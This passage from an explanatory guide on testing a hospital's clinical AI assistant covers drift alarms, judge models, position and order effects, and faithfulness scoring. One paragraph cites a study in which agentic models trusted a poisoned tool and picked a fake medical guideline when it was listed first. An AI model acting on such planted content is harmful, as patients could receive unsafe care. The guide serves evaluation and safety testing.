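*M* starts at zero, and *b* controls how strongly each record counts. If nothing has changed, *r* averages roughly zero and *M* grows by about one per record. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least about 1,000 records on average. After a real change, *M* grows much faster.

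Suppose *f* is 1 for notes in shorthand and 0 for others, 10% of the calibration notes are in shorthand, and *b* is 0.5. Each shorthand note then has *r* = 0.9 and multiplies 1 + *M* by 1.45. If *M* starts at zero, 16 such notes in a row set off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 10,000 makes false alarms about ten times rarer, and only six more notes are needed to reach it. But if clinic notes make up 5% of all records, the hospital's notes will dilute the signal, so the hospital should run a separate alarm for each site.

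The guarantee about false alarms is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, but in experiments 30 records were enough for good control. On three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, the adaptive alarms detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. When a language model proposed the features in plain words, staff could see what had changed, though they still have to find out whether the change does harm.

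### Sampled expert review

To estimate harm, doctors can review a random sample of cases each month while a judge model grades many more. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two, using the doctors' sample to correct the judge. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on the unreviewed cases + (doctors' rate − judge's rate on the reviewed cases).

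Suppose the judge finds errors in 6% of 2,000 unreviewed cases. On 100 reviewed cases, the judge finds errors in 5% and the doctors find them in 8%. The estimated error rate is 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but it is then less precise. The reviewed cases must be a random sample, because reviewing only complaints would overstate the error rate. At half an hour of doctors' time per case, 100 cases take 50 hours a month. The hospital should also sample the clinic separately, because only about five of 100 randomly chosen cases would come from there.

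The method raises an alarm when the average error rate since launch clearly exceeds the rate before launch plus a tolerance the hospital sets. It limits the chance of *any* false alarm over the whole period, which repeated monthly checks with ordinary confidence intervals would not do.

An average since launch rises slowly when the error rate jumps, and that delay matters in a hospital. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 12 months and then jumps to 15%. After one bad month the average has risen by only 10/13 ≈ 0.8 percentage points, and it takes more than three bad months to exceed a tolerance of 2 points, even with perfect estimates. The hospital should therefore also look at each month's figure and, without waiting for an alarm, investigate any single wrongful discharge that did serious harm.

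### Repeat tests after a model update

An input-shift alarm can't detect an update to the model, because the update doesn't change the patients' records. Before switching versions, the hospital should run both on the same test records and count how many answers change in each direction. If the supplier can change the model without notice, running it on a small fixed set of records every week would reveal many changes within days.

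A stable score on old records doesn't show how well the assistant handles new kinds of patients, so the hospital should also test it on recent cases from each site. It should keep the assistant's old outputs and have the judge model grade them again. If those grades change, the judge has changed, and a fall in the assistant's score may not mean the assistant got worse.

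## Testing whether the place of evidence in a long input matters

Accuracy on real records can't show whether the assistant overlooks facts in certain parts of a long input. A record with the allergy on page 140 is also longer than most, and probably belongs to a sicker patient. To isolate a position effect, a tester keeps the question and the decisive fact the same and varies three things separately:

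- **Position:** how far into the input the fact appears.
- **Length:** how much text the input contains in total.
- **Surrounding text:** what the rest of the input, often called filler, is about and how closely it resembles the fact or the question.

It is easy to change the position of the evidence and the length of the input at once. Adding pages in front of the allergy line pushes it deeper into the record, but it also makes the record longer. To change only the position, a tester has to move pages from behind the line to in front of it.

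### The 2023 "lost in the middle" result

Liu, Lin and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages followed by a question that only one of the passages answered, and they changed only the position of that passage. Across 2,655 questions, accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage was at the start or end and lowest when it was in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped.

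They also tested the models with no passages and with only the passage containing the answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1% of questions right with no passages and 88.3% with only the answer passage. When the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy could drop below the 56.1% it got with none.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines these controls into one measure. If *S* is the score in each condition, the share of the evidence's benefit that the model recovers from the full input is

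*R* = (*S*(full input) − *S*(no evidence)) / (*S*(evidence alone) − *S*(no evidence)).

A value of 1 means the model uses the fact as well in the long input as when it receives the fact alone, and 0 means it scores no better than it would without the fact. GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst results were below zero. The measure is meaningful only if the fact improves the score when the model receives it alone.

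Liu and colleagues also tried putting the question both before and after the text. In a simpler task, where models looked up a random code in a list of 300 pairs, this raised the score of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from as low as 45.6% to 100%. It hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, so a remedy that works for simple lookups may not work when a model has to read and interpret documents.

*HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start, so the curve of performance by position isn't always U-shaped. A tester should therefore try several positions instead of assuming that the exact middle is the worst.

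### Results for newer models

In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat were nearly perfect at finding stated facts at every position in a long input. But when models had to draw a conclusion from the facts, Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy dropped to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered towards the end. ChatGPT-5-mini became less accurate in the middle and later parts of long inputs when the prompt told it not to make things up. Hospitals often give such instructions, so a position test should use the assistant's exact prompt.

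*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, avoided harmful requests that it had to piece together from fragments. With inputs of 16,000 tokens, the results differed only slightly between positions. Because the test did not measure accuracy directly, it is only indirect evidence about how position affects it.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and developers' own results may not help much. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (May 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues looked for seven long-input tests in the official results for four recent models. No developer included any of the seven in its main results, although all four reported coding and agent tests. The researchers also examined 11 long-input benchmarks and found that none varied position, length and surrounding text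 together for reasoning tasks.

### Context Rot Evaluation

Zhang and colleagues designed Context Rot Evaluation to test whether the place of evidence in a long input matters, and ran it on nine models from five Chinese developers. They placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of an input of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest of the input with other maths problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and news articles. Each condition had 50 test problems.

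The table shows the change in accuracy at 64,000 tokens, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle. The paper gives no results with neutral prose for the last four models, which are newer releases.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Neutral prose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
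| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | – |

When the filler was other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right with the target problem at the end of the input and 8% with it in the middle, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got 98% in both positions. Position also seemed to have almost no effect on three of the newer models with this filler, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 50 points when the surrounding problems had no solutions. Testing with only the first filler would not have revealed this drop.

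The drop was often larger with longer inputs. For MiMo-v2-Flash with worked solutions, it was 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop with unanswered problems was larger at 8,000 tokens (32 points) than at 64,000 (18 points), so testing only at the greatest length can miss the worst case.

With only 50 problems per condition, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper's main table covers nine models at three lengths with worked solutions, and only 6 of its 27 comparisons showed a drop that remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Three of those six were for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small older model. MiMo-v2-Flash's 24-point drop at 32,000 tokens wasn't significant after the correction, although chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 0.1% of the time. The size of some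 drops is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the DeepSeek-V3.2 test with unanswered problems and a different random seed, its accuracy in the middle was 90% instead of 76%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test with multiple-choice science questions and inputs of 8,000 tokens. All nine models scored lower when the evidence was in the middle of the input, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop remained statistically significant after correction.

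### Whether the model can tell which question to answer

Liu and colleagues left the question at the end and moved only the evidence. Context Rot Evaluation moves the whole problem, so a model also has to work out which problem to solve. A doctor given 40 patients' records and asked "Should this patient be admitted?" might reasonably assume that the question is about the last patient. If it was about the twentieth, a wrong answer wouldn't show that the doctor had misread that record.

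The paper doesn't print its prompts, so readers can't check whether an instruction or label marked which problem to solve. Without one, the task would be much more ambiguous with some of the three fillers than with others. In neutral prose, the target is the only problem. Among worked solutions, it is the only problem without a solution. Among unanswered problems, nothing would distinguish it unless it came last. Three of the four newer models had large drops only with unanswered problems, which fits this difference in ambiguity.

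The wrong answers also suggest that models confuse the target problem with the filler problems. When the target was in the middle of the input, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers. But when the filler has no solutions, a model can't copy an answer from it, so a match that isn't a coincidence means that the model solved the wrong problem. With this kind of filler and the target in the middle, 77% of MiMo-v2-Flash's errors at 8,000 tokens were matches.

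As a control, the researchers left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Qwen's accuracy rose from 4% to 94%. This shows that the filler didn't prevent the models from solving the problem. It doesn't show how much of the earlier drop came from position and how much from ambiguity, because a copy at the end is easier to reach and also suggests which problem to solve. At 64,000 tokens with worked solutions, the extra copy brought two of the four models tested within 2 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end, but left Qwen 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short.

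In a more informative control, the researchers put two copies of the problem in the middle and none at the end. When the problem was placed among other unanswered problems at 8,000 tokens, repeating it raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%. Only the target problem appeared twice, so the models may have used the repetition to identify which one to solve. Repetition could also have made the problem easier to process, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

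Ambiguity, or interference from similar problems, therefore probably explains much of the drop in accuracy when the other problems in the input were unanswered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully separate a position effect from this interference. But ambiguity can't easily explain why Qwen's accuracy fell by about 30 points in neutral prose at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, where there was no other problem to solve. It is also a weaker explanation for MiMo-v2-Flash's 88-point drop, because every other problem in that input already had a solution.

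To help settle this, the tester could end every prompt with an instruction such as "Solve the problem about the bakery" and change nothing else. If accuracy on problems in the middle recovered, the models had probably failed to identify which problem to solve, but if it stayed low, they had trouble using text in the middle. The hospital can avoid most of the ambiguity by always putting the question about the patient at the end and moving only the allergy line.

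### Position effects in retrieval systems

Position may matter much less when retrieval software gives the model only a few short passages. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* with factual questions and four Llama and Qwen models. When they placed one relevant passage among four that were unlikely to mislead the model, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 79.0% to 82.7%, depending on where the relevant passage appeared. Across their controlled tests, position changed accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points.

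They then gave the models the top five passages that real retrieval software had found, in several different orders. None of the orders did significantly better than random shuffling, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model had done best. The researchers attribute this to good retrieval software ranking misleading passages highly as well as relevant ones, so a favourable position gives both more influence on the answer. For over 60% of questions, the top ten passages included at least one that didn't contain the answer but would make a model attempt an answer more than 80% of the time. Adding such a passage to the controlled test lowered accuracy by about 6 points, more than moving the relevant passage did.

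For an assistant that receives five retrieved passages, the hospital should therefore worry first about whether they include the allergy line, and then about misleading passages such as "mother allergic to penicillin". The study is much weaker evidence about an assistant that reads all 300 pages of a record, because it used short inputs and simple questions and reports average accuracy, which can hide a few dangerous errors.

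### Why models might use the middle less

One explanation for the U-shaped curve is that it comes from the structure of the model and is present before training. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a restriction called causal masking lets every token take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. Information from the first tokens can therefore reach the last token by many more routes than information from later ones. Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information directly to the next layer. These favour the end of the input, because the model uses the last token to predict what comes next.

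*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an untrained transformer in which each token takes an equal average of itself and all earlier tokens. With only three tokens and two layers without residual connections, the first token contributes 61% of the information at the last position, the second 28% and the third 11%. If residual connections supply half of each layer's output, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least influence.

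Chowdhury measured a similar pattern in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2, and it remained in Qwen2 after training. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed calculation that closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. It also showed that the methods transformers use to keep track of word order can strengthen the preference for recent text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) found that scrambling the words hardly changed the preference for certain positions in four small models, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on what the text says.

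These three studies measured how strongly a token influences the output, not how often the model gives a wrong answer. A fact could have less influence than others and still have enough to produce the right answer. Chowdhury also doesn't rule out that training could overcome the pattern.

The other explanation is that models adapt to what their training requires them to retrieve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to begin with the words at the start, and those trained to recall only the last few words did best with words near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together showed the U-shaped curve. A larger Llama model with the same training recalled almost everything, so these tasks don't always produce the curve.

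The two explanations are compatible, since a model's structure may make some positions easier to use while training determines how much the model compensates. Salvatore and colleagues also trained T5, whose input tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, to recall the whole list. It showed no preference for the start, which suggests that causal masking contributes to that preference.

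Training can greatly reduce the effect of position. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained two small models on questions that required them to find and connect evidence in long inputs. It then tested them with the relevant document in one of five positions among 20 documents, and they found it almost every time. Versions trained on two other datasets did worse when the document came later, with accuracy falling to about 71% for one and 40% for the other. Because the effect depends so much on training, a hospital can't infer its size from a model's structure and has to test the model it will use.

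### A position test for a penicillin allergy

The hospital claims that at most 1% of discharge plans for allergic patients will include a penicillin, wherever the allergy line appears. The claim covers only infections that doctors usually treat with penicillin, because the assistant could meet this limit on other infections without using the allergy line.

For each patient, the tester prepares the record as follows:

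1. Find every mention of the allergy, including indirect ones such as "given clarithromycin because of previous reaction", and remove them all. If one remains on page 3, moving the main line to page 150 tests very little.
2. Write one line that makes sense anywhere, such as "Allergy: penicillin (anaphylaxis, 2019)". Without a date, a line placed among notes from 2008 might look out of date.
3. Insert the line between documents at the start, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three quarters of the way through and at the end. Inserting it inside a document could make it appear to be about something else.
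4. Keep the instructions and the question in the same place, with the same wording, in every version.
5. Have a doctor who doesn't know the purpose of the test read a sample of the records and say whether a penicillin would be safe. If the doctor's answer depends on where the line is, the edit has changed more than its position.

The tester then repeats this with records of 10, 100 and 300 pages, and with three kinds of surrounding text: administrative text with no medical content, the patient's ordinary notes, and notes that mention other allergies or a relative's reaction to penicillin. The third kind shouldn't include "no known drug allergies", because that would contradict the allergy line and test how the assistant handles conflicting evidence.

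Five positions, three lengths and three kinds of text give 45 conditions. Testing 300 patients in each would take 13,500 runs, so the hospital could start with 50 patients, which takes 2,250. The smaller test would reveal large effects but couldn't show that the assistant is safe, because even with no failures in 50 patients, the true failure rate could be about 6%. The hospital should then test 300 new patients in the worst condition and in the usual one, since the worst of 45 results is probably partly due to bad luck.

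The scoring is simple because software can search each plan for the names of penicillins, including brand names and combinations. The tester should also run two controls, one with no allergy line and one with the line in a one-page summary. Some invented results for 300 patients with 300-page records and ordinary notes are:

| Version of the record | Plans that include a penicillin |
|---|---:|
| No allergy line | 240 of 300 |
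| One-page summary with the line | 0 of 300 |
| Full record, line at the start | 1 of 300 |
| Full record, line in the middle | 12 of 300 |
| Full record, line at the end | 0 of 300 |
| Full record, line in the middle and at the end | 0 of 300 |

The first control shows that the test can detect a failure, because the assistant usually prescribes a penicillin without the allergy line. The second shows that the assistant can interpret the line. With the line in the middle, 4% of plans include a penicillin (Wilson interval 2.3% to 6.9%), so the assistant clearly fails the 1% limit. The 12 patients who get these unsafe plans all get a safe plan when the line is at the end. If position made no difference, a split of 12 to 0 in either direction would happen only about once in 2,000 tests.

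The result looks much more reassuring on Xia's measure. The share of plans without a penicillin is 20% with no allergy line, 100% with the one-page summary and 96% with the line in the middle, so *R* = (96 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 95%. The measure is useful for comparing models or finding where information gets lost, but the hospital should judge safety by the 12 dangerous plans.

The tester should next check whether the finished prompts for those 12 patients contain the allergy line, since the retrieval software may have left it out.

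If the line is there and the model didn't use it, the hospital could have software copy the patient's allergies from the record to a fixed place just before the question. The last row of the table suggests this would work, but the hospital would have to repeat the test, since an extra copy didn't fully restore accuracy for every model in Zhang and colleagues' longest inputs. Copying also helps only with facts chosen in advance, such as allergies. It wouldn't help a patient whose only warning sign is an unusual remark on page 140.

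## Testing whether the order of options or candidates changes the choice

A permutation test checks for an order effect by running the same case with its options in different orders. The model passes if it picks the same option each time, wherever it appears in the list. Moving the allergy line tests for a position effect instead.

A list of *n* options has *n*! possible orders (1 × 2 × … × *n*). Two options have 2 orders, four have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million. A tester can usually run every order for up to four options. With five options, 200 cases would take 24,000 runs, so the tester normally has to use a sample of orders for longer lists.

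### Comparing two texts in both orders

Suppose the hospital uses a judge model to pick the better of two draft discharge summaries. It runs 200 pairs in both orders, with these invented results:

| Judge's choice over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---:|
| The same summary both times | 150 |
| Whichever summary came first, both times | 40 |
| Whichever summary came second, both times | 10 |

The judge is consistent on 150 / 200 = 75% of pairs. The excess for the first place is (40 − 10) / 200 = 15 percentage points. McNemar's test applies because every pair appears in both orders, and the squared form of its statistic is

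(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 900 / 50 = 18.

A value this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests, so the judge systematically favors the first position.

That preference explains the excess of 30 pairs. The other 20 changed verdicts, 10 in each direction, could be random. The hospital tests this by running one of the orders again, unchanged. If about 20 verdicts change, random variation is enough to explain the 20 in the original comparison. If none change, the judge reliably favours the first place in some pairs and the second in others, and the 15-point figure understates how much order matters.

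*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on 1,200 pairs of news summaries of similar length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The researchers also repeated identical prompts for a quarter of the articles. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical runs, but about 46% after a swap. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% between identical runs and 21% to 26% after a swap, so much of its inconsistency after a swap was probably random.

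Which position the judge preferred also depended on the layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. The judge favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. This test, like the position test, should therefore use the exact prompt the hospital will use.

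Judges also differ from one another on the same task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second text in both orders for 794 pairs and the first text in both orders for one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to balanced, picking the second text in both orders for 68 pairs and the first for 38. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026) gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and the best judge did so 24% of the time.

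### Why accuracy can hide changed decisions

Suppose doctors have marked the better summary in each of the 200 pairs, and the judge is right on 140 of the 150 consistent ones. On each of the other 50, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the better summary comes first in half of the 40 pairs and half of the 10, the judge gets 25 of these 50 right in each order. Its accuracy is (140 + 25) / 200 = 82.5% in both orders, although swapping the order changed 50 verdicts.

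The tester can see the effect of order by putting the better summary first in every pair, then second in every pair. Accuracy is 90% when the better summary is first and 75% when it is second.

### Multiple-choice answers

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) at NVIDIA used this method on multiple-choice questions, testing nine open models with every correct answer at A, then with every correct answer at B, and so on. The abstract reports that reordering changed accuracy by up to 6.1% on AGIEval, a set of questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT. The detailed results include larger changes of 7.6 points for Qwen-2 7B and 29.2 points for Mistral Nemo, whose accuracy ranged from 35.9% to 65.1%. Accuracy changed by only 2 points for Llama-3.1 405B, the largest model. In an ordinary exam the correct answers are spread over all the letters, so random reshuffling would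 usually change the total score by less.

Nalbandyan and colleagues also measured how often two answers to the same question agreed. Qwen-2 7B's answers agreed 72% of the time across different orders but 96% across repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7, so order caused most of its changes. For Llama-3.1 405B, the rates were 88.5% and 91%, so reordering changed its answers about as often as random variation did. These models are now old, but the comparison is easy to repeat on a current one.

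A tester who finds an order effect may want to know what the model is responding to. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a test with 60 triage prompts and four possible answers, such as "See a doctor within 24–48 hours". The researchers ran each prompt with the answers in all 23 other orders, for 1,380 runs per model, and counted how often each model kept the same letter and how often it kept the same advice. A model that keeps choosing B when the advice listed under B changes isn't basing its choice on the patient's condition.

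Changing the order of the options doesn't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because the second option is always B. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, GPT-4 showed both preferences in a simple word task, picking the first option 64% of the time and the option labelled B over the one labelled C 67% of the time. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used lists of up to 160 numbered options, and models chose early options more often as the lists grew. The researchers then reversed the numbering so that the first options had the highest numbers, and concluded that the order mattered more than the numbers.

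For long lists, the simplest approach is to test a few random orders. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* used five for its 100 exam questions. That is enough to estimate average accuracy, but it can miss order effects on single questions. If a fifth of all orders would change the model's answer, five random orders would all miss the problem 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Reducing this to below 5% takes 14 orders.

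A Latin square makes a small sample of orders more balanced. For ten options, it is a set of ten orders in which every option takes every place exactly once. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used a version of this design for questions with ten answers, each representing a different group of cultures. When models chose the answer for Confucian Asia, it was in first place 15.6% of the time, against the 10% expected if order had no effect. The Latin square prevents a preference for first place from favouring one answer in the totals, but any single decision can still depend on the order.

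### Choosing and ranking people or treatments

A test of candidate selection needs candidates whose correct ranking is known. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) created 210 résumés for 14 jobs by removing required qualifications from a suitable résumé or adding desirable ones. They tested pairs in both orders and groups of four in all 24 orders. All four models picked the stronger résumé of a pair more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time, although some of their other verdicts may have been ties rather than choices of the weaker résumé. In groups of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

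Other hiring studies found that models favoured the first candidate listed, or that the favoured position depended on the applicants. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) tested three older models and found that they tended to favour the first of two very strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. In comparisons between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. However, the researchers had selected résumés for which order changed the model's choice, so this figure doesn't show how often order matters for ordinary applicants.

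The average effect of order can be small in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine lists. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Even a small effect may decide whether a borderline applicant gets an interview.

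In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, order had a much larger effect when models chose between a genuine medical guideline and a fake one. They picked whichever came first about 73% of the time. Their accuracy was 82% with the genuine guideline first and 37% with it second, so testing only one order would have been badly misleading.

For a long list of patients, a tester can ask the model to compare two at a time and build the ranking from the results. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, did this with 30 emergency patients, which takes 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 comparisons, or 870 in both orders. They put each pair in a random order and then looked for circular preferences, in which the model ranks patient A above B, B above C and C above A. The coefficient of consistency is

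*ζ* = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number).

For 30 patients the largest possible number is 1,120, so 112 circular triples would give *ζ* = 0.9.

A high *ζ* doesn't rule out an order effect. If the tester always shows the patient who arrived earlier first, and the model always picks the first patient shown, there are no circular triples and *ζ* is 1, but the ranking is just the order of arrival. *ζ* also doesn't show whether a second run would give the same ranking. Among the three small models that Pokharel and colleagues tested, Llama 3 8B had the fewest circular preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings from run to run.

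### What the remedies cost and what they leave

The table compares the resources that three remedies require, assuming that swapping the order changes the model's choice in 25% of pairs, as in the invented example.

| Method | 200 pairs of summaries | Ranking 30 patients |
|---|---|---|
| One order only | 200 runs | 435 runs |
| Average over both orders | 400 runs | 870 runs |
| Declare a tie when the orders disagree | 400 runs and 50 ties to resolve | 870 runs and about 109 ties to resolve |
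| Score each candidate separately | 400 runs, plus a pilot study | 30 runs, plus a pilot study |

**Averaging over orders** gives a fair overall win rate because each candidate appears equally often in each position. It doesn't settle individual cases where the two orders disagree, since each candidate wins once. Choosing one order at random takes less compute, but it still gives one candidate the position advantage, with the candidate chosen by chance.

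More runs can break some of these ties. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model's underlying score is 5.0 for option *a* and 5.1 for option *b*, with a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so averaging over the two orders gives a tie. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, *b* wins 62.5% of the time across them. In their experiments with pairs of wall colours, raising the temperature revealed a significant preference in 8 of 12 cases. But reliably telling 62.5% from 50% takes about 120 runs per pair, and the result shows only which option the model prefers, not which is right.

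Averaging also does not remove biases unrelated to order. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the length of the summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, and swapping the order would not have corrected that.

To rank several models, a tester can instead estimate the effect of position statistically and remove it. In *OSCAR* (2026), this changed which model came top of a leaderboard. However, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs with inconsistent verdicts are often the ones that matter least for the final ranking, because the candidates are so close. This is somewhat reassuring for a hospital choosing between two suppliers, but less relevant to a single patient, whose treatment may depend on one close decision.

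**Declaring a tie when the two orders give different answers** prevents the model from making those decisions alone. The hospital could run every patient's record with "admit or discharge" and with "discharge or admit", and ask a senior doctor to decide whenever the advice differs. This doubles the number of runs and takes up doctors' time. It also misses some arbitrary decisions, because a model that is effectively choosing at random gives the same answer in both orders half the time. If 20 of the 50 changed verdicts in the example were random, about 20 of the 150 consistent ones probably were too. The method also misses any mistake the model makes in both orders.

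Letting the model declare a tie itself is less dependable. When Zarei and colleagues added "equal" as a possible verdict, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "equal", yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70% in one layout. Results improved when the judge also analysed each summary in writing and then compared the two on four separate criteria. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when judges used the same criteria without the tie option or the written analysis. But the judges then called at least half of the comparisons equal in both orders, and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%.

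A tie option can also change how much discrimination a test appears to show. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on résumés that differed only in a section of additional information. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked the first candidate, and some applicants appeared to succeed only 39% as often as Anglo applicants. When ties were allowed, the gap disappeared, and seven of the models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

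**Scoring candidates separately** removes candidate order from the prompt, and for long lists it is by far the cheapest remedy to run. Roy and colleagues also found that scores from 0 to 100 were more sensitive to missing qualifications than yes-or-no decisions were. After they removed three required qualifications, every model's average score fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate fell for only two.

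The difficulty is deciding which scores should count as a pass. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a score of 60 would pass with MiniMax-M3 but fail with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The hospital would have to set its cut-off in a pilot study and repeat the study whenever it changed the model.

Even when a judge scores each answer separately, the order within the scoring instructions can affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a rubric in a fixed order with rankings from balanced orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases, although some changes may be random.

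## Checking whether an output is faithful to its sources

The better of two discharge summaries may still contain an invented test result, so to measure faithfulness, a tester has to compare each statement in a summary with the patient's record, then look for important facts the summary leaves out.

### Splitting a summary into claims

The comparison has four steps:

1. Split the output into claims that can each be true or false separately. "A chest X-ray showed pneumonia in the left lung" contains two, one about the pneumonia and one about the side.
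2. Find the passage in the record that should support each claim.
3. Label the claim *supported* if the record establishes every detail, *contradicted* if the record conflicts with it, and *absent* if the record does neither.
4. Give each error a weight for the harm it could do.

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of legal claims, uses almost the same labels: "Supported", "Refuted" and "Not Found". *MedRiskEval* (2025) adds a label for sentences that need no support. General advice is one example of such sentences. The labelling rules in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) allow "Please take your medications as prescribed" even if the source doesn't mention it.

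The "absent" label is only as reliable as the search behind it. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that a claim without support in the supplied evidence may have support elsewhere. If the search misses the supporting passage, a true statement will look invented.

### A five-sentence discharge summary

Suppose the invented assistant writes this summary for a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots:

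| Sentence | Claims | Labels |
|---|---:|---|
| A 71-year-old woman arrived with a cough and a fever. | 3 | All supported |
| A chest X-ray showed pneumonia in the left lung. | 2 | Pneumonia supported, left lung contradicted (it was the right) |
| She received clarithromycin, and her oxygen level rose to 95%. | 2 | Both supported |
| Blood cultures were negative. | 1 | Absent (nobody took any) |
| She should take clarithromycin for five more days and see her family doctor in two weeks. | 2 | Both supported |

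The record supports eight of the ten claims, so the precision score is 80%. Scoring whole sentences would give 3/5 = 60%, so the tester has to choose the scoring unit in advance. The hospital's claim counts whole summaries, so this summary counts as a failure.

For the omission score, doctors read the record before they see the summary and list the facts it must contain. Here they list five: the diagnosis, the antibiotic and its duration, the follow-up appointment, a penicillin allergy, and a clotting test within three days. The test is needed because clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin. The summary leaves out the allergy and the clotting test, so the omission score is 2/5 = 40%.

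The hospital gives a weight of 1 to errors that probably wouldn't change the patient's care, 5 to errors that could change or delay treatment, and 25 to errors that could kill or seriously injure someone.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Wrong lung | 1 |
| Invented blood cultures | 5 |
| Missing penicillin allergy | 25 |
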